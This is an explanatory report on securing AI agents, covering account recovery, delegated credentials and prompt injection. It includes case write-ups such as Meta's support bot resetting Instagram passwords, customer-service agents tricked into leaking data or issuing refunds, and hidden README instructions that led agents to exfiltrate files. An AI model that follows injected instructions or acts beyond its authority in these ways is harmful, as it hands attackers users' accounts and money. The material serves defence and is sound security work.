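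A detector's score on known forgeries is weak evidence of how well it will catch forgeries from the next generation of video models. Device attestation should stay reliable for longer, because it doesn't depend on spotting anything odd in the picture. But it requires trusting the phone's manufacturer, and it can't rule out that a genuine camera was pointed at a very good screen.

All of these checks can work perfectly and still admit an impostor. If a fraudster puts his own photograph on a forged driving licence in someone else's name, he is alive, he is in front of a real camera, and his face matches the licence, so a better face matcher would not stop him. The document check has to catch the forgery, and NIST allows automated document checks to accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. These limits don't apply where software verifies a cryptographic signature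 embedded in the document, as it can with the chip in a modern passport. This fixed check replaces the model's judgement of whether the document looks genuine, and the model only has to compare the applicant with a photograph that the issuing state has signed.

### The Instagram takeovers

Account recovery is harder to secure than login because the person asking has lost the usual proof of identity. It is also tedious work for a help desk, which makes it an obvious candidate for automation. In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that can reset passwords. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the product page, which promises "Solutions, not just suggestions".

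Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on June 5, describes the failure. A user who was locked out could ask the tool, High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address the user gave matched the one on the account, but because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to whatever address the requester supplied. The requester could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password.

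Meta says it discovered this on May 31, disabled the tool the same day, cancelled the outstanding links and required a security check on the affected accounts. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the start of the breach to April 17, so it lasted about six weeks, and put the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta describes its count as an upper bound, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports it as "at least 20,225". The count includes everyone without two-factor authentication whose password somebody reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those people may have been recovering their own accounts.

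Press accounts differed. According to 404 Media, hackers said they had asked the chatbot to change the email address on the target account, and it did. One video shows a hacker naming the account, supplying a new address and promising to send back the code. The accounts taken over around that time included the Obama White House account and those of Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says that attacks reportedly continued after Meta announced a fix.

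The two versions conflict over two-factor authentication. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that the change of address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. Meta says the attackers could enter only accounts that lacked it, and *this week in security*, which was written with both versions available, agrees. Meta benefits if the scandal looks smaller, but it also has the logs and was writing to a law enforcement officer, so its version is more likely to be correct.

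The confusion may come from the code in the video. A code sent to an address proves that the requester can read mail there, but if the requester supplied that address a minute earlier, it proves nothing about who owns the account. NIST makes the same distinction. It does not count codes that confirm an email address as authentication, and it bars the use of email for a second login factor.

If Meta's version is right, the model understood the request and passed on an address, and ordinary code failed to check it. A more capable or more suspicious model might have noticed a problem, but nobody should have relied on that. If the hackers instead talked the chatbot into it, the model had the power to waive a rule, and a better model would only have been harder to persuade. On either version, the check belongs at an enforcement point between the model and the reset. Willison (2026) comes close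 to this view, doubting that the episode counts as prompt injection and blaming the decision to let a support bot complete a takeover in one step.

The reset tool could be safer still if it accepted only an account name and looked up the address itself, as the wholesaler's payment software could look up a supplier's account number. An attacker could then no longer put their own address in the request. But this would fix only the flaw that Meta describes. If the chatbot could also change the address on file, as press reports suggest, an attacker could change it first and then request an ordinary reset, so both resets and address changes need a check. NIST treats changing the phone number used for login codes as adding a new authenticator, with all the rules that apply to one, and changing a recovery address should be treated the same way.

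A simple test of whether the system refuses to send a reset to an address that isn't on the account would have exposed the bug before launch. Tests of a chatbot's helpfulness tend to measure how often it solves the customer's problem, so they would count every one of these takeovers as a success.

### Tests of customer-service agents

Meta was not the only company with a bug like this. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, a platform where companies pay researchers to report security flaws, spent a few weekends in 2026 testing other companies' customer-service agents without automated scanning tools. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the work earned more than $50,000 in rewards.

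Several of the agents accepted requests by email without verifying who sent them. An outsider could pose as a customer, and the agent would look up that customer's records or act on the account. Some companies did authenticate incoming mail, but the software that verified the sender and the software that looked up the account could read different addresses from the same message. The attacker passed the check with his own address and received someone else's data, even though each component worked as its developers intended.

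Confirmation codes had a similar weakness. One agent limited wrong guesses for each spelling of an email address, but many mail systems accept more than one spelling for the same mailbox, so an attacker could get more guesses by changing the spelling. Some companies' phone lines didn't share the chat agent's count of failures. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures per authenticator on an account and says that issuing a new code must not reset the count. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the same as the limit for false face matches, but an attacker who can restart the count isn't held to 100 guesses.

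The phone systems also accepted weak evidence of identity. Some trusted the caller's number, which a caller can fake. Others asked for facts such as the last four digits of a US Social Security number. There are only 10,000 possible combinations, and in one documented case the testers took over an account by trying them. NIST does not accept knowledge of even the full number as evidence of identity.

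Adding a human approver did not reliably help. In some tests, the employee and the agent saw different content in the same email, so the employee approved a harmless-looking request while the agent followed a different one. In another test, a customer's message contained an invented earlier exchange. The support software displayed it as a genuine approval from staff, and the agent issued a $4,200 refund. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight alone doesn't make such a system safe. An approver needs to see the exact action the software will take, with the account and amount taken from the company's own records.

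These cases are a skilled tester's successes, and nobody has published how many agents he tested without finding a flaw, so they can't show how common the flaws are. They are better evidence of where the flaws occur. In most of the cases, one component established who was asking, and another acted on a name or address taken from the message. A company can close that gap by having the login system attach an account number to the session and having every tool use that number, which the model can neither see nor change. Users who haven't logged in would get only public information.

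Small companies often don't know what their chatbot can do. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, points to the common feature that emails a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire used it to make a company send a phishing message from its own support address. Heaton advises treating each such feature as an action with its own check, even if it looks like a courtesy.

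### Writing and applying permissions

A model can handle authorization by judging each request individually or by writing a policy, a set of rules that conventional software then applies. A written policy is much easier to secure because people can read and test it before it takes effect, and the same request always gets the same answer. But a mistake in a policy affects everyone the policy covers and remains until someone finds it.

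Suppose a manager asks a model for a rule that lets sales staff see the invoices of customers in their own region. The correct rule checks that the employee works in sales and that the customer's region matches the employee's. If the model leaves out the second condition, the software still accepts the policy as valid, and salespeople can open the invoices they need, but they can also open those of customers in every other region.

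Say the firm has 500 employees, of whom 40 work in sales, ten in each of four regions, and 8,000 invoices divided equally among the regions. There are 4,000,000 possible pairings of an employee with an invoice. The correct rule allows 80,000 of them, and the faulty rule allows 320,000. The two rules agree on 94% of all pairings, but three quarters of those the faulty rule allows should be denied. If the firm tests only whether salespeople can open invoices from their own region, the faulty rule scores 100%.

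People complain quickly when an access rule is too narrow, because it stops them from doing their jobs, but a rule that is too broad inconveniences nobody, so ordinary use won't reveal it. A firm that corrects its policies in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them over time, and a model that learns from those corrections would pick up the same bias. Error rates for model-written policies are informative only if they count wrongful permissions and wrongful refusals separately.

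Software can often compare two policies exactly, which it can't do with faces or conversations. Before a new rule takes effect, a program can list the requests that the new rule would allow and the old one would not, or check that no combination of rules lets anyone outside payroll read salaries. In the example, the list would show a salesperson in the north opening invoices from the south. A manager would recognise this as wrong at once, though she might well not have noticed that the rule itself lacked a condition. The comparison can't show whether the manager asked for the right thing, so someone responsible for the data still has to read the list.

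Firms can also use a model to review existing permissions and suggest which to remove. Mistakes here mostly cause inconvenience. For example, the model may propose withdrawing a permission that an accountant hasn't used for eleven months but needs for the year-end accounts. This is tolerable if she can get it back quickly. Adding permissions requires more caution, and a second model is a poor substitute for the exact comparison because it may miss the same errors as the first.

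Deciding each request in real time is the riskiest use. The model typically reads a justification written by the person who wants access, such as "I need the client files for Thursday's audit". An intruder who has stolen an employee's account can write an equally plausible sentence. If the firm's records show that there is an audit on Thursday and that this employee is assigned to it, a fixed rule could grant the access without a model. If the firm keeps no such records, the model is judging only how convincing the sentence is.

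### Dividing the decision

A model is most useful where the input is messy and a fixed check can test its conclusion, or where a mistake is easy to reverse. The table applies this to the decisions above.

| Decision | The model may | The fixed check | Refuse or escalate when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the person in the document? | Score the likeness | The document's signature, device attestation and a tested threshold | A search suggests a duplicate, or the video looks manipulated |
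| Does the requester own the account? | Explain the options and collect the request | A saved recovery code, or a link to an address already on file | The requester has lost every registered method |
| May the recovery address change? | Fill in the form | A fresh login with an existing second factor | The requester cannot log in |
| Whose records may the agent open? | Work out what the customer wants | The account number attached to the session | There is no authenticated session |
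| Should a role gain a permission? | Draft the rule | A list of every newly allowed request | The list contains anything that the data's owner has not approved |

Escalating an account reset to a clerk adds little protection if the clerk just reads the chatbot's summary and approves the request, because the attacker then only has to convince the clerk as well as the chatbot. The clerk needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a new check of an identity document against the details the company already holds. Sending a message to the address already on file, then waiting before any change takes effect, also gives the real owner a chance to object.

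Refusing everyone who fails a check is also a poor policy, because some people lose their phone and email account together, and others never had the right documents. NIST advises services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that fewer of them need account recovery. It also requires an easy-to-find complaints procedure and recommends trusted referees, trained people who can help applicants unable to complete the usual process. Users who lost their Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

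## Giving an agent credentials and delegating authority to it

The quickest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern among individuals and firms. The agent can then do everything the user can do until somebody changes the password, and the records show its actions under the user's name. A long-lived API key is a similar credential, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. Delegation, which means passing some of one principal's authority to another, lets the user limit the authority the agent receives and revoke it later.

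### One delegation, step by step

Suppose an accountant at the wholesaler asks an agent to find out whether a supplier has billed twice for the same delivery. She is allowed to read every invoice, edit supplier records and approve payments up to £10,000. The agent needs to read invoices and delivery records. It assigns the invoices to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job and needs to read only that supplier's invoices.

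The agent gets its authority through OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a program obtain limited access to someone's account without learning her password. The agent's software opens her browser at the firm's authorization server, the service that issues tokens. She signs in and chooses whether to let the agent read invoices. If she agrees, the server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the agent's software exchanges it for a token. To protect this exchange, the software creates a secret at the start and sends the server only a hash of it. The server issues the token only to a program that can produce the secret, so an eavesdropper who copies the code can't use it. The token lists its permissions, called scopes, and an expiry time. The scopes don't include paying suppliers, so the token can't be used to make a payment, even if something the agent reads leads it to try.

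The token request also names the service where the agent will use the token, a practice called audience restriction and set out in RFC 8707. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes its standards.) Without it, a dishonest delivery-tracking service that received the agent's token could present it to the invoice service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires this restriction in any deployment that uses its authorization rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to name the server in every token request, and the server to reject tokens meant for anyone else. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass on a token it has received to another service, so the server must obtain its own token for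 that service.

The agent now has to give the sub-agent access. If it shared its own token, the sub-agent could read every supplier's invoices, and the invoice service couldn't tell the two programs apart. Token exchange (RFC 8693) provides a new token instead. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how the calling program presents its own credential together with the user's token, and the authorization server returns the new token with separate fields for the user and for the program acting on her behalf.

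Accounts of what this achieves differ. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the acting-party fields can nest, so that a token records the whole chain from accountant to agent to sub-agent. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol of its own, maintains that the exchange leaves no record of the original chain. The standard provides the fields but also lets a server issue tokens without them, so a firm has to check how its own server behaves. Neither source credits the exchange with guaranteeing attenuation, the narrowing of authority each time it passes on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains that the new scopes depend on what the requester asks for, and that a program can end up with scopes that an earlier party in the chain never had. If Kᵢ is the set of actions open to party i, the server has to enforce a further rule:

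Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ.

Macaroons, a token design from 2014, build this rule into the token. The issuer takes a secret key k and computes s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier), where HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. Whoever holds the token can then add a restriction, called a caveat, and use the old value as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier = 4417")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 10:15").

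The agent gives the sub-agent both caveats but only the last value, s₂. The sub-agent could add a third caveat but can't remove one, because that would require s₁ or s₀, which can't practically be computed from s₂. The invoice service, which knows k, repeats the calculation and tests each caveat against the request. Unlike with OAuth, the agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting the authorization server. However, any service that can check a macaroon also has the key to make one, so *AIP* recommends macaroons for simple cases where all the checkers are trusted. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check tokens without being able to issue them.

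A plain token is a bearer token, which anyone who has it can use. Two standards tie a token to its holder. Under DPoP (RFC 9449), the sub-agent's software creates a key pair, the server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token, and every request must carry a fresh signature made with the private key. Under mutual TLS (RFC 8705), the server ties the token to the certificate the software uses to open its encrypted connection. Under either standard, a thief needs both the token and a private key to use the token.

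The authorization server still has to identify the program making the request. SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, gives each running program a short-lived identity document. The platform issues the document after checking what the program is and replaces it automatically, so nobody has to store a password in a configuration file. The document identifies the sub-agent's program, as the sign-in identifies the accountant, but it can't show what the model has just read.

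Finally, the sub-agent requests an invoice. The invoice service checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience, then the holder's key, then whether the scope includes reading, and then whether the invoice belongs to supplier 4417. The service is an enforcement point, and no model takes part in its decision. If an invoice contains hidden instructions to fetch the payroll, the request fails even if the sub-agent follows them.

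| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | The user agreed to these scopes | Whether the scopes are narrow enough |
| Audience restriction | The token works at one service | Misuse at that service |
| Token exchange | Who is acting for whom, if the server records it | Whether authority shrank on the way |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Authority can only shrink | Whether anyone chose sensible caveats |
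| DPoP and mutual TLS | The sender has the matching private key | An intruder who can use that key |
| SPIFFE | Which program is asking | What the program's model has been led to do |

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used delegated authority to copy data from many companies without having to fool a model. Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, runs AI chatbots on corporate websites. It held OAuth tokens for hundreds of companies' data because customers had connected it to their own systems, often to Salesforce, where firms keep customer records and support cases.

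The security firm Mandiant investigated and found that the intruders got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens (Salesloft, *Trust Center*). Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, that the thefts from Salesforce ran from about August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce itself had no vulnerability, since it received valid tokens from what looked like Drift.

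The intruders then searched the stolen records for more credentials. According to Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, someone logged in with the stolen credential on August 12, explored for several days, and on August 17 copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens but saw no sign that anyone had used them. The tokens' owners had relied on Drift's security, probably without knowing that Cloudflare used Drift.

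Audience restriction wouldn't have helped, because the thieves used the tokens at the service they were meant for. Short lifetimes would have helped only a little, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, and the final export was quick. Holder binding would have stopped a thief who had only the tokens, but these intruders were inside Drift's environment and might have found the private keys there too. If Drift had kept the keys in hardware that doesn't release them, the intruders would have had to work from Drift's machines. An address restriction would have had a similar effect, because Salesloft publishes the addresses that genuine Drift traffic comes from, and the thieves connected from others. Narrower scopes would have limited the loss even if every other measure failed, provided the chatbot could do its job without permission to export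 every support case.

### What agent frameworks provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how much of this protection comes with the software developers use to build agents. They assumed that an attacker controls everything a model outputs, and asked whether the agent could still exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product designed to meet the requirements they propose. Several of their ratings are also matters of judgement.

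The paper considers four threats. An agent may misuse authority it legitimately has (the confused deputy problem), or a thief may replay its token from elsewhere. Injected text may lead the agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task, and an attacker may take over a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs. The paper derives eight requirements from these threats and rates the July 2026 MCP specification against them.

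| Requirement | MCP specification, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every party's authority traces back to a human grant | Partial |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Absent |
| A token works only for the program it was issued to | Partial |
| Credentials are short-lived | Provided |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial in one table, absent in another |
| Revocation reaches every enforcement point promptly | Partial in one table, absent in another |
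| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Absent in one table, partial in another |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | Partial |

Three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight by default and prevented none of the four threats. MCP's defaults gave partial protection against token theft and none against the other three. The evidence is uneven, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and relied on reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification of MCP. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the results are best read as a list of work left to the developer.

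MCP's rules are optional and can't protect a server that ignores them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. For most firms, these ordinary failures are probably a more pressing danger than the gaps in the specification.

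To fill the gaps, Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program of about 160 lines placed between agents and tools. At each delegation, it issues a new token that is short-lived, narrower than the last and tied to the receiving program's identity, and it checks every tool call against that token. They compared it with their own runtime in which all agents share one broad bearer token. In 2,000 simulated delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

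Both numbers follow from the setup. A token without restrictions reaches everything by definition, and 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned. Dantuluri and Sundi emphasize the ratio less than the fact that a sub-agent's reach does not grow with the environment. That is an advantage, but its size depends on how narrowly a firm can describe the task. If the wholesaler's sub-agent had to search all invoices for duplicates, it would need access to all of them.

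The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a restriction or using the child of a revoked token. It rejected all 200,000 randomly generated or altered tokens, which mostly confirms that its signatures work. A stolen token still worked for an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to skip it. Nobody has yet tested the broker with a live model or inside one of the frameworks, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not released it.

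### Keeping the decision away from the model

Dantuluri and Sundi treat their last requirement as the essential one, because anyone who hijacks a model that decides its own permissions can control those permissions. One objection is that the best models now resist most injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives this some support in its summary of attacks on 27 models. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it.

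However, resistance depended heavily on the attacker's wording. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the injected request was crude, and in every trial when the text presented the action as necessary for the user's task. A perfect score against one set of phrasings is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist others. A firm may also switch to a cheaper model and forget that it relied on the old one to prevent misuse of its permissions. An enforcement point works the same way whichever model the firm uses.

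Scopes alone are too coarse for delegating authority to an agent. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which determines the tools an agent can call, from per-call authorization, which determines whether it may make a particular call with particular values. An audit of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found that all three have capability gating but none has per-call authorization by default. A framework typically looks up the tool's name, checks that the arguments have the right form and runs the tool, so an attacker's account number passes the check. In a demonstration with a mocked payment system, LangChain's normal process changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's.

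Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, refuses any tool not on a list, any restricted value not on an approved list, and any amount outside a set range. Where needed, it also requires a key that helps prevent a request from running twice. It refused the payout change, and in further tests it let through none of 48 prepared attacks and none of 29 unauthorised requests from a model that was given the reason for each refusal and tried again. In a separate check, it allowed all ten legitimate requests.

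The prepared attacks exposed a bug in an earlier version, which refused only amounts above the limit. Computers use a special value, NaN, for "not a number", and because "NaN is greater than the limit" is false, the check let NaN through. The corrected version requires the amount to be a real number between zero and the limit. Fixed rules can be wrong too, but a developer can find and permanently correct the mistake, which is much harder with a model's judgement.

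The approved values must also come from a source the model can't change, so the wholesaler's agent must not be able to edit the supplier records that the payment check relies on. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and bars model output from every stage of policy-making, including drafts written in advance. This ban seems stricter than necessary when a person reviews an exact list of what a drafted rule would newly allow, but it is right for anything that can change during a conversation.

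None of this stops misuse within the granted authority. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy, but a scope check can block only actions outside the scope, so their result must depend on the test attacker attempting something outside the narrowed grant. If the accountant's agent may both read invoices and send email, it can email the invoices to a competitor, and each step passes its own check. *Bounded Agents* uses a similar example to show that ordinary tokens don't record which permitted actions must not be combined.

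Limits on single actions have the same weakness when actions add up over time. Fifty payments of £9,900 to approved accounts would each pass a £10,000 limit but total £495,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems. A running total catches this case, but someone has to anticipate each total that matters.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why no list of permitted actions can be complete. The same command to delete a file may be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who prompted it and what the user wanted. To tell the two apart, a system would have to determine which input caused the action, where that input came from, and whether the action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues concede that there may be no perfect way to do this. Labels that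 follow data through a system can provide some of this information, but a model or a person usually has to judge the user's goal. A model can still be useful here if its only power is to refuse actions that the fixed rules would allow, because an attacker who hijacked it would gain nothing beyond what those rules already permit.

An agent with very narrow permissions has to keep asking for more, and NIST warns that users then learn to click "allow" without reading. MCP's procedure for extra permissions makes this worse over a long session, because it advises the agent's software to request new scopes together with all the earlier ones so that it doesn't lose any. An agent that needed to edit one record at 9 a.m. may therefore still be able to edit records at 5 p.m. For a rare and risky action, a separate token that expires after one use would be safer.

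### Withdrawing authority from a running task

If the accountant notices her agent behaving oddly and cancels its access, the invoice service may keep accepting the agent's token. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the authorization server, and a cancelled token's signature is still valid. If tokens last an hour and she cancels at a random moment, the current one will work for another 30 minutes on average, long enough for 1,800 requests at one per second. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 150 requests. The service could instead check every request with the authorization server, which makes cancellation almost immediate but means that no agent can work while that server is down.

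The server must also cancel the refresh token, or the agent will obtain a new access token. It must then end the sub-agents' access. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* passes a cancellation down the chain, so that a sub-agent's token fails once its parent's does. With macaroons, the firm may not know who holds the narrowed copies, but every copy carries the original identifier, so a service can refuse them all by refusing that identifier.

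Cancelling everything below a certain point can remove access that is still needed. For example, the sub-agent that reads invoices may also be working for an auditor. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that revokes single links in the map of delegations, so that a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority remains. The sub-agent then needs separate tokens for the two jobs, or it could finish the accountant's cancelled task under the auditor's authority.

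Work the agent has already handed over is harder to stop. A payment may be waiting in a queue that checked the token when the request arrived and won't check it again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses this combination of delegation and background work. The practical answer is to check authority again when the payment leaves the queue, just before it takes effect.

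The Drift case shows that the kind of credential affects who can revoke it, and that late notice delays customers' response. Salesloft could invalidate its customers' OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that identified Drift, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves in each outside service. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, Salesloft notified customers that day that they needed to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was affected. The thieves could no longer use the tokens during those three days, but Cloudflare had no reason to start replacing the secrets in its support cases.

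### Logs that lead back to a person

After an incident, the firm needs to know whose authority each action used. For the sub-agent's invoice request, a useful log would contain the accountant's approval and its scopes, each later token exchange, the identity of the program that made the request, the exact arguments, and whether the request was allowed. It should include refused requests, because a sub-agent that suddenly asks for payroll files may be under someone else's control.

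NIST describes the common practice of installing an agent on an employee's computer with all of the employee's permissions. Because the agent runs under the employee's account, the firm cannot tell the employee's actions from the agent's. The agent needs its own identity, linked to the employee's.

To make tampering evident, the logging software can include a hash of the previous entry in each new one:

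hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log can do that, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder can't change. The thieves in the Drift case tried to hide the theft by deleting the export jobs they had run, but Larsen and colleagues report that this didn't affect the logs, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft almost to the second.

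A complete log still can't show that a person meant what she approved. If the accountant had already clicked "allow" forty times that morning, the log will correctly trace the forty-first action to her, whether or not she meant to approve it. *Authorization Architectures* argues that people should be able to contest an agent's action afterwards, as well as trace it and limit it in advance, and finds few documented systems that reliably offer all three. To contest an action, the accountant would need a log she can read and somebody with the power to reverse the action.

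### Standards at NIST and the IETF

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the abstract of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) NCCoE has published a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, but not yet a draft project description, and it has left open whether a practical demonstration will follow. A firm that needs rules for agents now will have to take them from existing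 standards.

The IETF has finished several of the basic parts, including token exchange, audience restriction and both methods of holder binding. OAuth 2.1 is still a draft, although MCP already requires authorization servers to implement it. NIST points to three newer efforts that build on this base. WIMSE deals with the identity of programs that work across several systems, and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant extends the existing ways of delegating access. Transaction Tokens would carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents and help ensure that the authorization narrows along the way. *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, a separate draft of August 28, 2026, is also a work in progress.

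The largest gap is between organisations. Within one firm, a single authorization server can issue every token and enforce the narrowing rule, and a competent team could build that today. But *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the relationships in an MCP deployment may cross organisational boundaries, where each organisation typically has its own server. According to *AIP*, one organisation can't check another's OAuth tokens unless the two have arranged this beforehand. *AI Identity* reports that both the NIST project and industry guidelines regard the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption. Until such a format exists, a supplier that receives a request from the wholesaler's sub-agent can generally verify that it comes from the wholesaler, but has to trust the wholesaler's claim that the accountant approved it.

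## Keeping untrusted data from steering a model's actions

A narrowly scoped token limits what an agent can do, but the text the agent reads can still determine what it does within those limits. The wholesaler's agent may pay suppliers, and anyone who emails it an invoice writes part of the text the model uses to choose the payee.

### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Markers in the text a model receives show where the developer's instructions, the accountant's request and the email begin, and developers train models to give the accountant's words more weight than the email's. But this training produces only a tendency. The model computes its reply from the whole text, and nothing in that computation prevents a sentence in the email from having the same effect as one from the accountant.

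Databases once had a similar problem. Programs pasted customers' input into commands written in SQL, a database language, so a customer who typed SQL could change the command. The solution was to set the command's structure first and then add the input as a value that the database never interprets as code. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and they cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably gave models a usable way to separate instructions from data.

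Legitimate documents also often contain instructions. An invoice includes payment instructions, and a supplier may ask by email for a reply by Friday. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that count every instruction in a document as an attack, since the user may have asked the agent to follow that document. They define an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

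An attacker can exploit this by presenting a change of bank details as a routine part of paying a bill. If the accountant has asked an agent to pay today's invoices, the agent may treat the change as part of its job and fill in the new account number without exceeding any of its permissions.

People may not notice such instructions either. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents install software whose README files, the guides that come with it, contained hidden instructions to send out private files. Up to 85% of the attacks on a commercial agent succeeded. None of the 15 people in a user study noticed the instructions. Twelve rule-based and six model-based detectors also failed to catch them reliably without too many false alarms.

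### Filters and training

The weakest defences rely on recognising an attack. A filter blocks incoming text that looks malicious, and training shows the model many attacks and rewards it for ignoring them. Google uses both in Gemini, and also removes suspicious links and asks users to confirm some actions. Training helps. SecurityWeek reports that one automated attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

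Safety filters built for chat may do little to protect agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 jobs, such as fixing bugs and deploying software, with prewritten attacks hidden in places like file names, configuration files and terminal output. The agents ran real commands in isolated containers. Without defences, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to a model judge, and 15.4% according to fixed checks. By the first measure, the rate for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. In a subset chosen because attacks often succeeded, about 44% still worked against agents with chat-safety filters. Defensive instructions in the prompt cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also reduced the number of completed tasks by an amount that varied by model.

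All these attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker can adapt by trying something, seeing what happens and revising it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found adaptive attacks more effective. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack.

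A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is safe. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training defence and describes attacking it with an automated optimiser. In most configurations the optimiser never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against fixed attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to keep secrets out of a model's replies against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in application code, which examined each reply before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't carry over directly to actions, because a fixed check can more easily keep known secrets out of a reply than decide whether a payment is what the accountant wanted.

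### How well current models resist

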